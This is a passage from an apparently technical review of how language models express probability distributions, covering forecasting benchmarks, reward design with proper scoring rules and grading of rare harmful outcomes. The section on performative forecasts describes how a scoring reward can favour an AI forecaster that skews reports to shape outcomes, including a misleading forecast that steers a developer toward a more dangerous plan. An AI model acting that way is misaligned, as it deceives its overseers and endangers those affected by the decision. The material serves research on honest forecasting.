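| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 23.9% | 38.8% | 23.0% |
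| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 21.7% | 13.8% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 16.6% | 8.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 15.2% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Mercury 2 | February 2026 | 8.5% | 1.3% | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.7% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 3.4% | 0% | 4.1% |

The two best models did better on combined distributions than on single ones, while the others did worse. There were only 80 combined tasks, so Nemotron's advantage could be due to chance, but GPT-4o's advantage and GPT-5.4's disadvantage are probably too large to be.

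The zeros may be due more to the width of the distributions than to their number of modes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 9.6 per cent of the tasks with narrow distributions but only 0.5 per cent of those with wide ones, as would happen if its answers clustered around one typical value. The team calls the 80 combined tasks "multimodal", but some of their distributions have only one peak, so the benchmark doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations.

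### How a model can pass without the right modes

Abaskohi and colleagues suggest that the strongest models find mixtures easier because mixtures cover a wide range. A model with varied answers can then pass even if it covers the modes imperfectly. The arithmetic of the test supports this. With 100 answers and 10,000 reference draws, the largest gap that still passes is about

√(ln(2/0.0001)/2) × √(1/100 + 1/10,000) ≈ 0.22

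Like the CRPS, the test is not very sensitive to errors in the modes, because it compares cumulative distributions, in which nearby errors cancel. Suppose the true distribution is an equal mixture of two normal distributions whose centres are four standard deviations apart, which gives two clear peaks. The cumulative distribution of a single normal with the same mean and variance as the mixture differs from the true one by at most 0.10, so a model that drew from that normal would almost always pass. A model that never produced an outlying mode with 15 per cent of the probability would also almost always pass. A model that split its answers 70:30 between two distant modes that should be equal would pass more than half the time.

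The benchmark includes the arcsine distribution, which has a mode at each end of its range, although the team counts it as a single distribution. The models passed 10.4 per cent of the arcsine tasks on average, against 13.0 per cent for the normal distribution. But the arcsine's cumulative distribution differs from that of a uniform distribution by at most 0.11, so a model could pass by spreading its answers evenly and showing neither mode.

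The team also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares smoothed densities and so depends more directly on the heights of peaks and valleys. A lower divergence means a closer match. On the text tasks, Nemotron had a pass rate of 40 per cent and GPT-5.4 one of 10.5 per cent, yet GPT-5.4 had the lower average divergence, 0.30 against 0.48. Nemotron's high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that it reproduces the shapes of distributions. A more direct check would be to divide the range at the valleys and count the answers in each part.

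### Estimating real quantities

Models usually have to work out a distribution for themselves. OpenEstimate (Renda et al., October 2025) asked models for distributions over 178 averages: 74 from a US health survey, 61 about company finance and 43 about salaries. Most questions included random conditions. For example, one was about the average weight of adults who have diabetes and take medication for depression. Because of these conditions, few of the answers were likely to appear in the models' training data.

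The team built a baseline from five random records, such as five patients or five job postings. The table gives each model's CRPS divided by the baseline's, so a figure above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline.

| Model | Released | Salaries | Health | Company finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 4.56 | 2.76 | 1.13 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 3.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
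| o4-mini | April 2025 | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 2.50 | 1.65 | 1.04 |

A sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, did far worse because it misread units. The mean of o4-mini's distribution was closer to the truth than the baseline's on 74 per cent of the health questions, 51 per cent of the finance questions and 37 per cent of the salary questions. When the team used o4-mini's estimates as a starting point and combined them with the five records, the result still beat the records alone on about 70 per cent of the questions in every domain.

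These results don't show whether the models can state a distribution with two modes, because the prompts offered only normal, log-normal and Beta distributions, none of which can have two modes away from the ends of its range. Renda and colleagues asked for the distribution's parameters, for five quantiles, or for a mean and standard deviation. The choice made little difference, but all three methods required the model to use one of those three distributions.

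### Stating intervals for future events

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions about future quantities in the news, such as the annual shortfall in the supply of silver. The models could search about 320,000 news articles, and each had to state a median and a 90 per cent interval. The best intervals, from Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), contained the outcome 79.1 per cent of the time. Grok 4 (July 2025) reached 76.4 per cent, GPT-5.4 reached 75.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 61.5.

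Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found a larger shortfall on rough numerical estimates, where the models' 99 per cent intervals contained the answer only 65 per cent of the time on average. They attribute this to models behaving as if they were sampling from a distribution with its tails cut off. Cutting off the tails would also remove any small mode far from the main one.

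Low coverage can result from leaving out a mode or from a single peak that is too narrow. A median and an interval also cannot express two modes, because a single normal distribution can have the same median and interval as forecast A.

### Growth that may end in collapse

Quantities that grow quickly and may suddenly fall are a better test, because a forecast of one often needs a mode for continued growth and another for collapse. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) generated such quantities with the strategy game Freeciv. Each model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts figures such as a civilisation's treasury up to 210 turns later. For each of 2,310 numerical questions, it states the 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent quantiles, which the team scores with the CRPS.

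These five quantiles can show two large modes, but a mode with less than 10 per cent of the probability could lie entirely beyond the last one.

At the longest horizons, about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the stated 10 per cent quantile. The forecasts seem to have omitted or badly underweighted a mode for collapse, especially since treasuries fell by more than 40 per cent from their peak in 91 per cent of the games. But forecasts with a single mode placed too high would produce the same result.

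The same team, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that stronger models can do worse on such questions. They ranked 29 models, from a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), by a general index of AI capability. More capable models tended to have a better CRPS when forecasting Freeciv 30 turns ahead (rank correlation 0.67), but a worse one at 210 turns (−0.42). They also tended to do worse on simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health intervention reversed them (−0.62), but better when growth was linear before a similar fall (0.61).

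More capable models extrapolated the growth further, which raised their 90 per cent quantiles but left their 10 per cent quantiles much the same. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast consumer prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend. Its medians were about seven million times the eventual outcome, so it must have given stabilisation a probability of less than half.

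The epidemic test is a little unfair to forecasters who allow for both growth and decline, because every simulated epidemic ended in decline. Suppose cases will either reach a million or fall to 1,000, and the true chance of growth is 20 per cent. When cases fall, a forecast with the correct probabilities has a CRPS of about 40,000, while one that rules out growth gets a perfect score of zero. Over many such epidemics, the correct forecast would have the better average, about 160,000 against 200,000, but a test set containing only declines can't show this.

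That objection is weaker for the team's measles data, which covers 1,339 US state-seasons from 1928 to 1962 and wasn't selected for severity. The correlation in that data was still −0.41 at 20 weeks. Large numbers may have had too much influence on this result, though, since five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases. On influenza, where growth was less explosive, more capable models did no worse.

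Yes-or-no questions didn't reveal the problem. On matched Freeciv questions, such as whether a treasury would exceed its current level, more capable models had better Brier scores. They still did when Merrill and colleagues calculated the scores from the models' own quantiles, so the change of question format doesn't explain the reversal. A single threshold can show whether a model gave growth too much probability, but not how far above the outcome it placed that probability.

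None of these scores shows whether a forecast had two separate modes or one wide peak. For yes-or-no questions, Lee and colleagues propose rerunning each game many times from the same starting point. Doing this for numerical questions would reveal the true distribution, and testers could then check the position and weight of each mode in the forecast against it.

### Tournaments and time series

*Programming Prescience* (2026) describes a quarterly forecasting tournament in which bots submit a full distribution for each numerical question, so a forecast could have two modes. Its evidence comes from interviews with 15 people who build these bots and covers how the builders work, not the shapes of the bots' forecasts.

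Researchers also test language models on time series accompanied by text that might explain a coming change. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called Context-is-Key, which has 71 such tasks with five versions of each. It represents each forecast as 25 sampled futures and scores it with a version of the CRPS that gives extra weight to the period the text concerns. About 60 per cent of the time, 25 samples would include none from a mode with 2 per cent of the probability. The average CRPS would include the penalty for a wrong mode, but a reader could not identify the error from that average.

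*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced the TimesX benchmark, which covers 190 series of search trends, commodity prices and exchange rates. Many of its comparisons use a scaled absolute error, which favours forecasts of the median and doesn't measure whether a forecast has the right modes. The results also show that testing a model on data from before its training cutoff can understate its error. The error of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, was about 15 per cent higher on data from after its cutoff than on earlier data, while a specialised time-series model's error rose by only about 2 per cent.

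### Which way of asking keeps the modes?

None of these studies tested a model on the same two-mode question in every format, so comparing the formats requires combining evidence from different tests.

Asking a model for a few summary numbers takes little effort, but the format can leave out a mode that the model might otherwise have stated. In *LEAP* (2026), a language model gives a central estimate for each piece of evidence, and a fixed table supplies the spread. When the prior (the starting distribution) comes from data, the system discards estimates more than four standard deviations from the prior's mean as probable mistakes, such as wrong units. The same rule would discard evidence for a real but distant mode.

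Sampling a model's answers repeatedly can produce a distribution of any shape, but the answers are often too alike. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that models failed to reproduce even simple distributions, and that larger or more advanced models such as Gemini 3.0 Pro (November 2025) still had this problem.

The sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely next piece of text, also affects how often each mode is sampled. Suppose the first digit of an answer determines its mode, and the model gives the two possible digits probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. At a temperature of 1 the samples keep that ratio, but at 0.1 it becomes about 98 to 2. In UnpredictaBench, Nemotron passed 5 per cent of text and code tasks at a temperature of 0.1, 34 per cent at 1 and 40 per cent at 1.2.

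Asking for ten values at once helped more, raising Nemotron's pass rate from 35 to 52 per cent and OLMo 3 7B's (late 2025) from 6 to 24 per cent, but it didn't help Llama 3.2 1B (September 2024). Each value in a list can depend on the earlier ones, so a model can choose later values to cover the range. This also makes the test easier to pass, because the test assumes independent draws. Turning reasoning on raised the pass rates of four models by at most 3.5 percentage points.

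**Token probabilities.** A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, or fragment of text. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) shows how to combine these probabilities into a distribution over whole numbers when each digit is a token. If answers run from 000 to 999, the probability of 900 or more is the probability that the first digit is 9. In the filter example, if a model gave the first digits 0 and 9 a probability of one half each, we could see both modes without sampling.

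This removes sampling noise, but it can't add modes that the model's own probabilities lack. For Llama 3.2 1B, Abaskohi and colleagues found that token probabilities closely matched the sampled answers, and both missed the two ends of a U-shaped Beta distribution. Piskorz and colleagues estimate the quantiles of a model's answers from its internal activity. Their method has the same limit because it predicts what sampling would produce. Token probabilities can still improve on stated intervals. Epstein and colleagues found that they reduced overconfidence at high confidence levels.

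If a model reasons before answering, its token probabilities depend on that reasoning. A model whose reasoning points to collapse may give growth almost no probability, even though the reasoning in another run would have pointed to growth. The tester would need to average the probabilities over many runs.

**Weighted scenarios.** A tester could ask the model to list possible scenarios, give each a probability and describe the outcome within each. This seems the most promising format for separate modes because the model has to put a number on each scenario. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, would have had to state the probability of a currency reform. A computer could then draw samples from the stated mixture, which would avoid the models' poor sampling.

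The evidence for this format is indirect. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asks models for explicit probabilities over 300 airports, so the format can handle many alternatives, but the probabilities describe travellers' choices, not numerical forecasts. Nguyen and colleagues have a time-series model generate possible futures and a language model rank them. The rankings are not probabilities, and the language model cannot add a future that the time-series model never generates.

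### Narrower answers after post-training

Developers train a language model to predict text, producing a base model, then train it to follow instructions and be helpful. This second stage, called post-training, seems to make answers less varied. Abaskohi and colleagues compared three small base models with their post-trained versions on the text and code tasks.

| Model | Released | All: base | All: post-trained | Combined: base | Combined: post-trained |
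|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | September 2024 | 11.3% | 2.8% | 16.3% | 2.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | December 2025 | 17.8% | 16.6% | 13.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | February 2026 | 16.6% | 13.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% |

The paper describes post-training as slightly improving pass rates, but its figures show that pass rates fell for all three models. Only Llama's drop on combined distributions, from 13 passes to 2, is clearly too large for chance to explain. On one task, the post-trained Llama also covered less of the true range and favoured lower values.

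Merrill and colleagues tested larger models, comparing base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 (July 2024) on 100 simulated epidemics that grew and then declined. At the longest horizon, post-training made the CRPS at least ten times worse on 41 per cent of the series for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter model. It did no such damage on series with steady linear growth, so it worsened forecasts specifically when growth gave way to decline. The CRPS doesn't show whether post-training removed a mode or moved the whole forecast upwards.

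### Do newer models do better?

Whether newer or more capable models do better depends on the test. In QuantSightBench, newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors. But in UnpredictaBench, GPT-4o did better than GPT-5.4, which came out almost two years later. Merrill and colleagues also found that more capable models did worse on long-range forecasts of growth and collapse.

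The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Because the trends conflict, these results are a poor guide to how well the newer models handle separate modes. Rerunning the same benchmarks would show whether the newer models give more varied answers and better-calibrated intervals, but testing how well they handle separate modes would also require questions whose true distributions have known, well-separated peaks.

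## Does training on a proper score make a model's forecasts honest?

Developers can use a proper score to train a language model as well as to grade it. They pick events with known outcomes that don't appear in the model's training data. For each event, the model generates reasoning and then a probability, and the probability's score against the outcome becomes the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that earned high rewards.

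### From a score to a reward

In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question several times. Training reinforces the answers that scored above the group's average and discourages the rest. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance, the model makes the four forecasts below, and the reward is minus the Brier score. The middle columns show each reward minus the group's average.

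| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average | Average after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.205 | +0.295 | −0.055 | −0.73 |
| 60% | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.025 | +0.09 |
| 70% | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.035 | +0.31 |
| 90% | +0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 | +0.33 |

A single outcome can reinforce the wrong forecast, but over many such events the 70 per cent forecast is reinforced the most. Subtracting the average reward doesn't change this, because it shifts all four rewards by the same amount.

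Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which favours the 90 per cent forecast, as the last column shows. The four rewards are more spread out when the event doesn't happen (0.24 against 0.13), so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the gain. With this division, training pulls forecasts clustered around 70 per cent towards about 84 per cent and, once they get there, towards about 92.

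Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect when they trained a small language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. The share of forecasts on the right side of 50 per cent was almost the same in both cases, so a check on accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

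With more than two outcomes, the division can distort the weights of modes in other ways. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it effectively divides each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs. Suppose three modes have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and rewards vary twice as much when the third occurs. Training then pushes the model towards forecasts of about 56, 33 and 11 per cent. In the paper's experiments, the division made the model's probabilities worse but left its top choice about as accurate.

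To help keep training stable, many developers also subtract a penalty from the reward when the new model drifts from the old one. If the old model usually forecasts 50 per cent where the evidence supports 70, the penalty keeps some forecasts near 50. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, left out both the division and the penalty so that the reward would depend only on the proper score.

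Weighting the reward by the outcome causes a similar distortion. If forecast A is true and a developer triples the score whenever the outcome is near 3, the report with the best expected score puts 75 per cent on the bell at 3. In *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) tried a weight that grew with the observed wind speed. The CRPS improved by 26 per cent on days with extreme winds, but the Brier score for whether extreme winds would occur got 18 per cent worse because the model predicted them too often. They recommend a version of the CRPS that gives more weight to high thresholds instead of high outcomes. This version remains proper and improved forecasts of extremes, but made forecasts of ordinary winds somewhat worse.

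### Five proper rewards compared

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, a language model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. They repeated the training with each of five strictly proper rewards. These were the log, Brier and spherical scores, Beta(2,8), which gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8), which gives more weight to errors near 50 per cent. Each run had 200 steps of 32 examples. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't.

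| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.1099 | 72.5% |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.0434 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.0568 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.0538 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.0449 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.0954 | 73.7% |

Training with each of the five rewards improved the Brier score by more than the choice of test questions could easily explain. For comparison, always forecasting the base rate of 28.5 per cent would give a score of 0.204.

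Beta(8,8) improved calibration only a little, probably because it gives errors at probabilities near 10 per cent about a thousandth of the weight it gives errors at probabilities near 50 per cent. Most of the events didn't happen, so low probabilities mattered a lot.

The differences between the other four are less certain, because the team trained each model only once for the main comparison. When they trained the log and Brier versions three times each, the log version had a better average Brier score (0.1651) than the Brier version (0.1662). The scores of the three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gap between the best and fourth-best rewards in the table.

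The team also used a statistical model to estimate where the improvement came from. For both the log and Brier rewards, about 60 per cent came from reducing bias, the tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. The Brier-trained model gained more from using information about each event, and the log-trained model gained more from reducing random variation. This difference appeared in all three runs, even though the average ranking figures were identical.

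These results are good evidence that a proper reward can improve stated probabilities, but they provide no evidence about forecasts with several modes, because every question was yes or no.

### Why the same optimum leads to different models

Training a model on the score later used to grade it doesn't always give the best result on that score. Of the five models, those trained on the spherical and Beta(2,8) scores each ranked third on their own score, and the one trained on the Beta(8,8) score ranked last on its own.

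Landsgesell and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned (further trained) the tabular models TabPFN and TabICL. They compared in detail versions of TabPFN trained on energy scores with different exponents β. The version trained with β = 0.5 scored among the best at every exponent they tested, while versions trained with larger exponents did not consistently lead even at the exponents they were trained with. Training on squared error reduced RMSE by about 1 per cent on average but worsened some scores that use the forecast's density.

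If a model could set a separate forecast for every situation and saw each situation many times, every strictly proper score would lead it to the same forecasts. In practice, most situations occur once, and the same network produces all the forecasts, so improving one can worsen another. The choice of score then affects which errors training corrects first and which it leaves in place. If an event happens after the model gave it a 1 per cent chance, the log score pushes the forecast up 50 times as hard as it would if the forecast had been 50 per cent, while the Brier score pushes about twice as hard. In a small dataset, one such surprise can have a large effect on a model trained on the log score.

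Landsgesell and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two models. One is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, and the other is perfect except on a fifteenth of the inputs, where it is wrong by 2. The first model does better on squared error (0.01 against 0.27), while the second does better on an energy score with β = 0.2 (0.08 against 0.63).

Even with unlimited data, a model that cannot produce a distribution of the right shape can only learn an approximation. If outcomes follow forecast A and the model can produce only a single normal distribution, training on the log score leads to forecast B, which has a standard deviation of 3.04, while training on the CRPS leads to a standard deviation of about 3.62.

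Landsgesell and colleagues suggest choosing the training score by experiment, like any other setting. They did not separate the score's effects from those of training time, model capacity and other settings, so β = 0.5 may not be best elsewhere.

### Rewards for whole distributions

When a language model answers with a number, the simplest reward is minus the squared error of each answer. This amounts to the improper "predictive model choice criterion", so the model does best by giving the mean every time. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) instead treats 12 answers to the same question as one forecast, calculates its CRPS, and rewards each answer by how much it improves that score.

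Suppose the outcome is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. Together, the three answers have a CRPS of 0.89, where lower is better. Without the 8 it would be 1.25, and without the 3 it would be 1.00. The 8 is further from the outcome than the 3, but it gets more credit because it is the only answer above 5.

On five datasets about computer code and molecules, this reward gave much better 90 per cent intervals. Their actual coverage differed from the intended 0.90 by an average of 0.03, compared with 0.42 for the squared-error reward and 0.15 for ordinary training on the correct answers. These gaps were measured after adjusting the width of every method's forecasts.

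Park and colleagues also used an artificial task whose true distribution is a mixture of two normal distributions. For an input of 0, the distribution has two equal modes about six standard deviations apart. They judged performance on this task by RMSE and by how well the average predictions ranked the outcomes, so the results don't show whether the model learned both modes. They caution that their reward doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the true distribution. With only 12 answers, it rewards spread slightly too little.

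Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, had a model state its whole distribution directly. GPT-OSS-20B read a program written for a graphics chip and gave probabilities for eight ranges of speed relative to a reference program. One version was rewarded only when its most likely range was correct, and the other two added a Brier or CRPS term to that reward. Calibration error started at 0.441 and fell by 0.031 with the correctness reward alone, 0.106 with the Brier term and 0.025 with the CRPS term.

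The CRPS accounts for the distance between ranges, so its poor results surprised the team. The scale of the terms may be part of the reason. A model that is certain of the range next to the right one loses 1 point under their Brier term but only a seventh of a point under their CRPS term, so the CRPS may have had little influence compared with the reward for correctness. The team didn't report whether any forecasts had two modes.

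These methods build on earlier work that rewarded a model for stating how likely its own answer was to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier score of the stated confidence. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the resulting model had a calibration error of 0.03, against 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1 per cent against 63.0. On other kinds of questions, calibration error was higher for both models, at 0.21 and 0.46.

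The log score would not work in this reward, because a model could earn more by being wrong on purpose. Suppose its best available answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Giving that answer with 60 per cent confidence earns −0.07 points on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0. With the Brier score, an answer that has chance p of being right, given with confidence p, earns p² on average, so an answer more likely to be right always earns more.

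### When the forecast changes the outcome

The proof that honest reporting is optimal assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, but it fails for many public forecasts. Suppose an AI system publishes the probability that someone will break a chatbot's filter this week, and a high forecast attracts more attackers. If the system reports r, the true chance becomes, say, 20 per cent plus half of r.

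| Report | True chance after the report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.26 |

Only a report of 40 per cent is accurate, but a report of zero has the best expected score. If r is the report and f is the true chance after it, the expected score is (r − f)² + f(1 − f), where lower is better. Normally the forecaster can't change the second term. Here a lower report makes the event less likely and so easier to predict, which reduces the second term by more than the inaccuracy adds to the first. Under the log score, the best report is about 18 per cent, which makes the true chance about 29 per cent.

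Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a report a fixed point if it is accurate after it has influenced the outcome, as when reporting 40 per cent leads to a 40 per cent chance. They prove that no strictly proper score always makes fixed points optimal, and that under fairly mild conditions the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. For yes-or-no events, they can design scores that bring the best report as close to a fixed point as they like, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. They show that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, which would include a forecast over three modes.

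Accuracy would not solve every problem either. In the bank-run example, issuing a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would make that the actual chance of a run. An honest forecast of 90 per cent could therefore cause a run that an honest forecast of 10 per cent would probably have prevented. Under the example's formula, the report with the best Brier score is 100 per cent, even though a run then has only about a 95 per cent chance.

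Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose asking for a separate forecast for each way people might respond to a prediction. A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases may prompt restrictions that make it wrong, but forecasts of cases with and without restrictions can both be right. Accurate forecasts are then possible, but Boeken et al. prove that ordinary proper scores still don't reliably reward them.

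A proper score can reward a dishonest forecast when the forecast affects which option is chosen, because nobody observes what would have happened under the other option. Suppose harm has a 30 per cent chance under one plan and a 90 per cent chance under another, and a developer will choose the plan with the lower forecast. A forecaster who reports both chances honestly expects a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. If the forecaster instead gives the safer plan a 95 per cent chance of harm, the developer chooses the more dangerous plan, and the forecaster expects a score of 0.09 for the honest forecast of 90 per cent.

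Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One ties the forecaster's score to how well things turn out for the decision maker. The other estimates only the gap between the forecast and the distribution it caused, which in the filter example is (r − f)². If the same report led to two independent outcomes, multiplying the two errors would give an unbiased estimate of this gap, but most public forecasts have only one outcome. Chan (2022) had earlier combined scoring with audits in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* and found a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation.

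Whether training rewards manipulation also depends on how it is done. Turtel and colleagues used events that had already resolved, so no forecast could change an outcome and training could not reward manipulation. A developer who trained a model on the results of its own published forecasts could reward it. But if the developer repeatedly retrained the model to match the latest frequencies, without rewarding it for influencing them, its forecasts in the filter example would rise from 0 to 20, 30 and then 35 per cent, approaching the accurate 40.

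### A good report is not evidence of a belief

An honest report matches the forecaster's belief, but what this means for a language model is less clear. Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly assume that an AI system has beliefs its reports could match. A score depends only on the report and the outcome, so it can't show whether that assumption is true.

A model's stated probabilities can improve without any change in what it represents about the world. Isotonic regression, for example, improved the Brier scores of several language models by adjusting their probabilities after they had stated them. Training might teach a model to make a similar adjustment itself, such as lowering every forecast by a few points. Much of the improvement that Turtel and colleagues measured came from lower bias, which such an adjustment could produce.

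Ye and colleagues separate two reasons a forecast can fall short: the model may not have found the relevant evidence, or it may have stated a probability that the evidence it found doesn't support. Their trained model improved on both, and its Brier score on one set of questions with two or more possible answers fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Separating the two comes closer to testing honest reporting than a single score does, but it still compares the model's reports with evidence, not with anything inside the model.

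Evidence about a model's internal representations has to come from its internal activity, which researchers often study with a probe, a simple model trained to predict something from that activity. Damani and colleagues trained one to predict whether answers were right. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 55 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The confidence stated by the model trained with the Brier term did so 69 per cent of the time. But the probe used activity from the model trained only for correctness, so the comparison doesn't show whether the Brier-trained model's stated confidence matched its own internal activity. A simple probe can also miss information that a more complex one would find.

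A better test would apply the probe to the same model that states the forecasts. If the probe predicted outcomes better than the stated probabilities did, the model would contain useful information that its reports left out. For a forecast with two modes, researchers could look for a separate internal signal for each scenario, such as one for a filter being flawed and one for it being sound. They could then strengthen one signal and check whether the stated weight on the matching mode rose. A rise would be evidence that the signal helps produce the forecast, and no score of the forecast could provide that evidence.

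## Can forecasts of rare, harmful outcomes be graded?

Forecasts about safety often have a large mode at "nothing happens" and a small one far from it. Most chatbot filters have no serious flaw, and most places have no war deaths in most months. People who want to prevent harm care mainly about the small mode, but it has very little effect on a forecast's average score.

### The cost of leaving out the small mode

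Suppose the outcome is d with probability w and 0 otherwise. An honest forecaster states exactly this, and a complacent one is certain of 0. Their cumulative distributions differ by w between 0 and d, so the complacent forecaster's expected CRPS is higher by w²d. The honest forecaster's expected CRPS is w(1 − w)d, so leaving out the mode at d worsens the expected score by a fraction w/(1 − w). The score doubles if w is 50 per cent but rises by only about 1 per cent if w is 1 per cent.

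In the filter example, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, and exactly 900 attacks get through with it and 10 without it. The honest forecast has an expected CRPS of 8.81 attacks, and the complacent one has 8.90. A third forecast gives the right chance of a flaw but predicts 11 attacks instead of 10 when there is no flaw, and its expected CRPS is 9.79. The penalty for being off by one attack in the ordinary case is therefore eleven times the penalty for ignoring a 1 per cent chance of 900.

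The complacent forecaster also scores better on 99 per cent of filters, but only by 0.09 each time. On a flawed filter the honest forecaster scores better by 17.7, which outweighs its losses on 199 sound filters. The honest forecaster therefore has the better total score whenever more than 0.5 per cent of the filters so far have been flawed.

If the complacent forecaster gave the flaw zero probability, its log score becomes infinite when the first flawed filter turns up. Until then, the complacent forecaster scores better by 0.01 nats per filter.

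### How many cases are needed?

If harm has probability w in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − w)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/w, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A tester therefore needs about 300 cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a 1-in-100 event at least once, and about 3,000 for a 1-in-1,000 event.

A single outcome is not enough to check a stated probability. Suppose the true chance of harm is 1 per cent and a rival forecast puts it at 2 per cent. By the earlier formula, the log score needs about 3,100 cases, about 31 of them harmful, to tell the two forecasts apart with 80 per cent power. The cases also have to be independent, so a hundred runs of one agent count as only one case if a single flaw could affect them all.

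### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* why it is a mistake to grade forecasters only on disasters, even though uneventful cases provide so little evidence. They note that the public usually starts judging forecasts after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter over the lack of a warning before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A higher court acquitted them in 2015.

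In the simulation, each outcome comes from a normal distribution with variance ⅔ and a mean that varies from case to case. The perfect forecaster knows that mean. The unconditional forecaster always gives the overall distribution of outcomes. The extremist knows the mean but always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | Log score, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | Log score, highest 5% of outcomes |
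|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. If the tester scores only the cases where a disaster happened, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it would believe after learning that a disaster had happened. In the filter example, that means predicting 900 attacks every time. Weighting scores by the outcome during training causes a milder form of the same problem, and Wessel and colleagues note that adding extra copies of extreme cases to the training data does too.

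Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts of US economic growth and inflation for 106 quarters. A model whose volatility could change over time scored best over all quarters, but a simpler model with constant volatility beat it on the roughly 10 per cent of quarters with the weakest growth. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared, implausibly, to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

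Selecting cases by their outcome is misleading even when forecasters aren't being compared. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that calibrated forecasts then seem to have underestimated extreme events. It is safe to select cases by what the forecaster said, as in the earlier calibration checks.

### Threshold-weighted CRPS

A tester can emphasise extreme outcomes without discarding any cases. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the squared gap at each threshold x by a weight v(x) chosen in advance:

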